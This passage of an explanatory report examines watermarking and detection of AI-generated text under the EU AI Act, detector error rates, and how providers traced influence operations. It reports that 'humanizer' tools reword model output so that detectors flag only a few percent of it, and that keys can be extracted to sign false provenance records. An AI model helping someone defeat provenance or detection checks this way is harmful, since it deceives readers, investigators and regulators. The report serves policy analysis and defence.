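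Signatories also have to provide a detector, free of charge in most cases, and delete submitted content once they have checked it. They must give the public access to the detector if the public may see the content. Because watermarks in plain text are less reliable, the Code lets providers limit detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, until better methods become standard.

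Someone with a suspicious picture may have to try many companies' detectors. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They could adopt a common method for sending queries, share a single detector, or add a public marker to the content that names the right detector.

The Code also requires marks to withstand common changes, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. It asks signatories to assess deliberate attacks as well. But it sets no minimum detection rate. Until the authorities recognise suitable benchmarks, signatories test their marks by their own standards, subject to review by the authorities. A provider whose text watermark disappears in translation could argue that nothing better is technically feasible.

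### How the law treats open-weight models

Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot or an image application, and has no general exemption for open-source systems. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission's final guidelines distinguish these systems, which the duty covers, from components such as models. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says general-purpose models fall outside Article 50, although the guidelines encourage their makers to build in marking.

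Most of the responsibility therefore passes to whoever turns the weights into a product. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies an existing generative system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. The company must then mark the outputs, even if it inherited no mark from the original developer.

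The Code normally requires signatories to forbid users to remove signed records, but under an open-source licence they need only mention in the documentation that users should leave the records in place. The Code also excuses providers from keeping the signing key confidential where that isn't possible, such as when a program runs on the user's computer. This exception is realistic, but a user who extracts the key can sign false records with it.

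Individuals fall largely outside these rules. The Commission says the Act doesn't cover a person who makes deepfakes for purely personal reasons and posts them on social media, though other laws may apply. The Act also doesn't require platforms that only pass on other people's content to mark it, and the guidelines only encourage them to preserve marks. Someone can download an unmarked model and use it to deceive people privately without any company having broken Article 50.

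The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the Code's section for providers. They include Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have published model weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models are among the most widely used, are not on the list. The Act still applies to them if they offer generative systems in the EU.

### Anthropic's detector and the case for audits

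Anthropic follows the Code's division between files and text. Anyone can use its free Claude Content Checker to look for a C2PA record that Claude attached to a picture or other supported file. The text detector is in private preview, and access is open to applications from regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and companies that need to check their own Claude outputs to comply with the Act. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

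A university can therefore ask to check a student's essay, but the student can't independently run the same check. Nemecek and colleagues object that the company sets the detector's threshold, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results. The Code does let users request a signed copy of a result that includes a hash of the text. The copy proves which text the detector examined and what result it gave, but not how often the detector makes mistakes.

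Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release matching outputs with and without the watermark, and to release detectors that report a score as well as a verdict. They also ask providers to disclose how strongly they apply the watermark and whether they switch it off where the model has little choice of words. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of a provider's text carries a usable watermark.

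Some questions, such as whether each customer has a separate key, would remain even if companies published all of this. Nemecek and colleagues therefore call for accredited auditors, error rates for different languages and kinds of text, a shared test procedure, and a way to contest results without relying solely on the provider. They also want a common interface for detectors and criticize the Code for not specifying one. This criticism is only partly fair, because the Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2027 but doesn't say how.

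An audit also avoids the main drawback of a public detector, which is that people can use it to test whether they have removed a mark. An auditor can inspect the keys and measure the error rates in private, then publish the results. Disclosing the watermark's settings should also carry little risk, because people can remove the mark by paraphrasing or translating the text without knowing them.

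## From identified content to a finding of manipulation

Suppose a company writes a press release in French, has Claude translate it and publishes the English version under its own name. Now suppose an advertising agency has Claude write news stories, signs them with the names of invented reporters and spreads them over dozens of websites made to look unconnected. The translation and the news stories would carry the same Claude watermark, and a detector could show only that Claude had probably worked on both.

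To tell the two apart, an investigator has to find out who published the text and whether they hid their identity from readers. Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public debate with the intent to deceive or covertly influence people, typically while concealing who is behind them. An operation can meet this definition without using AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute in Israel that people in Russia promoted with ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, so a search for AI watermarks would have missed most of the deception.

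### Detecting generated text without a key

If a text carries no watermark, or the verifier has no access to the detector, a classifier may still recognise it as generated. Pangram and GPTZero are two commercial examples. Anthropic points out that the makers of such software don't have its watermark key and rely on habits of phrasing, such as a fondness for "this isn't X, it's Y". Nobody has to list these habits by hand, because the classifier is itself a neural network that learns them from examples. Emi and Spero's technical report on Pangram (2024) describes the training:

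1. Collect texts written by people, and have a language model write a counterpart to each on the same subject and of similar length.
2. Train the classifier to tell the human texts from their counterparts.
3. Run it on a large collection of other human texts and pick out those it wrongly flags.
4. Generate counterparts to these as well, add both to the training data and train again.

Matching the texts in pairs keeps the classifier from relying on subject or length. Later rounds of training concentrate on the human writing it is most likely to misclassify. Pangram divides a text into segments, gives each a probability of being generated and combines these into an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Pangram has no random key from which to calculate a p-value, so its false-positive rate has to be estimated by testing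 it on human writing.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports such a test on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Four language models wrote a counterpart to each. With both detectors set to flag any score of at least 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the generated passages, depending on the model that wrote them, and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%.

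A detector that made no errors in 1,992 passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.15%. That would be low enough for a teacher checking one suspicious essay, but a platform that checked a million human posts could wrongly flag 1,500.

Both detectors did worse on passages of fewer than 50 words. Among short restaurant reviews, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of those written by humans, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. GPTZero missed 7% to 20% of the generated reviews, and Pangram missed 0% to 7%. Pangram also missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but judging by the percentages, this was probably only two passages out of nine.

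### Edited text

Many people write a text themselves and have a model improve it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers before and after Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote them. They then put all the rewritten abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords generated text to evade detectors. The table shows the share of texts flagged for the 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, before chatbots could have helped write them.

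| What happened to the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini reworded it | 64% | 38% |
| Gemini reworded it after reading the whole paper | 80% | 45% |
| Gemini wrote a new one from the paper | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini did any of these, then the humanizer reworded the result | 1.5% | 4.0% |

A researcher who asks a model to polish an abstract is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who has a model write it and then uses a humanizer. However, the rewording went beyond correcting grammar, because the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still described the research correctly.

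Jabarian and Imas had found a year earlier that Pangram still caught nearly all longer texts after a different humanizer, StealthGPT, had reworded them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. The two studies used different humanizers, kinds of text and versions of the software, so it's unclear which difference made Pangram fail. A detector's success against one humanizer may not carry over to others.

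Both detectors also have a "mixed" label for texts that seem partly generated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for the "AI" label. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts, and Pangram's rose sharply when they counted "mixed" as AI. A university that punishes students for a "mixed" result therefore can't rely on the error rates published for the "AI" label.

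Pangram and GPTZero sometimes disagree. For the newspaper study, researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI-generated. Nobody knew how the articles had been written, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

### Writers working in a second language

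In the best-known study of unfair detection, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023 on essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English exam. According to *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average, but only 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, probably because people with a small vocabulary in a second language tend to choose predictable words.

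Those results are weak evidence about a classifier trained in the way Emi and Spero describe, which doesn't simply measure predictability. The newer tests of Pangram and GPTZero also leave it unclear how well these detectors work on non-native writers. Jabarian and Imas did not report results for non-native writers separately, and Karr and colleagues state that they did not evaluate multilingual writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examines academic writing by non-native speakers, but its 13 publicly available detectors include neither Pangram nor GPTZero. A school with many non-native speakers should test its detector on essays they wrote under supervision before using it on anyone's homework.

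### Searching the provider's records

A provider that keeps its users' conversations can also search them for a suspicious text, even a reworded one, as Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023. The provider converts every answer it generates into a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. To check a submitted text, it converts the text the same way, finds the closest stored answer and reports a match if the two are close enough.

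If a provider matches a text to an answer in its records, it can look up the account that received the answer, the time and the prompt. This can reveal much more than a watermark. "Translate our press release" and "write 50 comments that sound like ordinary voters" might both produce watermarked text, but the prompts show what each user wanted.

The search covers only one provider's records, and only for as long as the provider keeps them. It also becomes less reliable as the collection grows, because a larger collection is more likely to contain an unrelated answer that resembles the text. Krishna and colleagues tested it on 15 million outputs, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The problem is worse for short texts, since thousands of people may have received nearly the same birthday greeting.

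Storing conversations to find a few deceptive texts puts every user's privacy at risk. The provider has to keep private letters, medical questions and unpublished work from millions of people, and thieves or courts might obtain them. Krishna and colleagues also warn that a public search could reveal whether particular text is in the records. For example, an employer could submit an employee's resignation letter and learn that a chatbot had helped with it. Allowing only approved investigators to search would reduce that risk, but the provider would still have to store the conversations.

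### How three operations came to light

Providers often find a suspicious account first, then read what it generated and look for the same words online. The following three cases began in different ways.

The advertising agency in the opening example is based on one of them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had banned an account used to run about 70 fake news sites, which it traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations in the region. To a reader or a social media platform, the sites looked like separate local newsrooms, but Anthropic could see that a single account was producing their articles. The sites' shared hosting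 confirmed the connection.

A tip from Meta started the second investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote posts for Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets, and longer articles for real news websites. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. According to Facebook, some of the pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI could also see Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager. In one prompt, the user explained that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

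In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI began by investigating a set of generated social media posts, which led it to the institute's website. The prompts, unlike the posts, showed that users had written to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI could not establish how these users were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.

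Both companies use the Breakout Scale to measure how far content spreads. It runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. It does not measure whether anyone believed the content.

| Operation | What first drew attention | What the provider could see | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company's news sites | An investigation already under way | One account writing for about 70 sites | Category Two, with little engagement from real readers |
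| "Manuel Godsin" | A tip from Meta | A manager's instructions and the purpose of an article | Low end of Category Four, because African news sites ran the articles |
| International Burke Institute | Generated social media posts | Requests to hide the users' Russian origins | Low end of Category Three, with 10,000–20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels |

Neither company mentions a watermark in its account of these cases, and a watermark could hardly have helped. Anthropic disclosed its text watermark only in August 2026, and OpenAI announced textGrain in October. Watermarking the articles on the 70 sites would not have distinguished them from honest journalism, because American newspapers also use AI widely and seldom disclose it. A separate key for each account could have linked the sites, but only by making every customer's text traceable.

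Another case in OpenAI's February report shows that a post's reach may have little to do with its text. A user connected with Rybar, a Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers received 57.

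Providers know even less about the harm that follows. The same report describes a romance scam run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers asked ChatGPT to prepare daily reports listing each victim and the final payment they hoped to take, which they called the "kill". These daily reports suggest the scammers were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify the figures because it saw only what the scammers typed. To prove the losses, an investigator would need payment records or statements from victims.

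### When the operator runs the model

None of this evidence is available if the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. The developer receives no prompts, has no account to ban and doesn't know where the user is.

OpenAI's February report describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who had access to such models. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a progress report on the campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish the wording, which is the only reason OpenAI learned of the campaign. In other reports, the user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

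OpenAI then had to look for the campaign's posts much as an outsider would. It searched for an unusual hashtag mentioned in the progress report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, attached to the same memes. Many of the accounts dated from late October. Most of the posts had no engagement, and none of the campaign's videos OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views.

Platforms can look for such patterns without knowing which model wrote the posts. They know when accounts were created, which internet addresses people log in from, and who reposts whom. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen. None of them seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI still linked them to an operation it had already found, because they reposted that operation's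 material and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. The accounts that quoted the tweet were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended all of these independently.

To show deception, the platform needs evidence that the accounts misrepresent who runs them, such as an "African" news page with administrators in Russia. Coordination alone isn't enough, since members of a real campaign group may also join at the same time and share the same posts. Operators also try to avoid leaving these patterns. One operator uploaded a work report to ChatGPT with advice to build lifelike personas, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity.

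Investigators have less evidence when messages are private. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes experiments in which a small open-weight model learned to imitate a person's style from about 75 of their emails. People who had been warned to be suspicious still judged more than half of the imitations genuine. The training takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200. A fraudster could use such a model to ask someone's friends for money, one at a time. Each email would be too short for investigators to detect a watermark reliably, even if the model added one, and they would have no network of accounts to find. The recipient's best defence is to phone the supposed sender on a number they already know.

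### What labels do to readers

A platform that detects generated content can label it for readers. Altay and Gilardi tested the effect of such labels in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), which reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false news headlines, written by people or by AI, with labels assigned at random. The label "AI-generated" lowered their ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether or not it was true and whoever had written it. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of the label "false". Participants had assumed that a model wrote the whole article without supervision, but a detected watermark does not show this.

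Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found no such effect for longer arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

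The type of text may explain the difference. Someone who sees only a headline has little to judge it by except its source, while someone who reads an argument can also weigh its reasons. Both studies asked people what they would share, which may differ from what they share on a real platform.

Labels based on watermarks could also penalise the wrong people. The company that published its translated press release under its own name would leave the watermark in place, and some readers might trust its true statement less because of the label. An operator who used an unmarked open-weight model to write for false personas would avoid the label.
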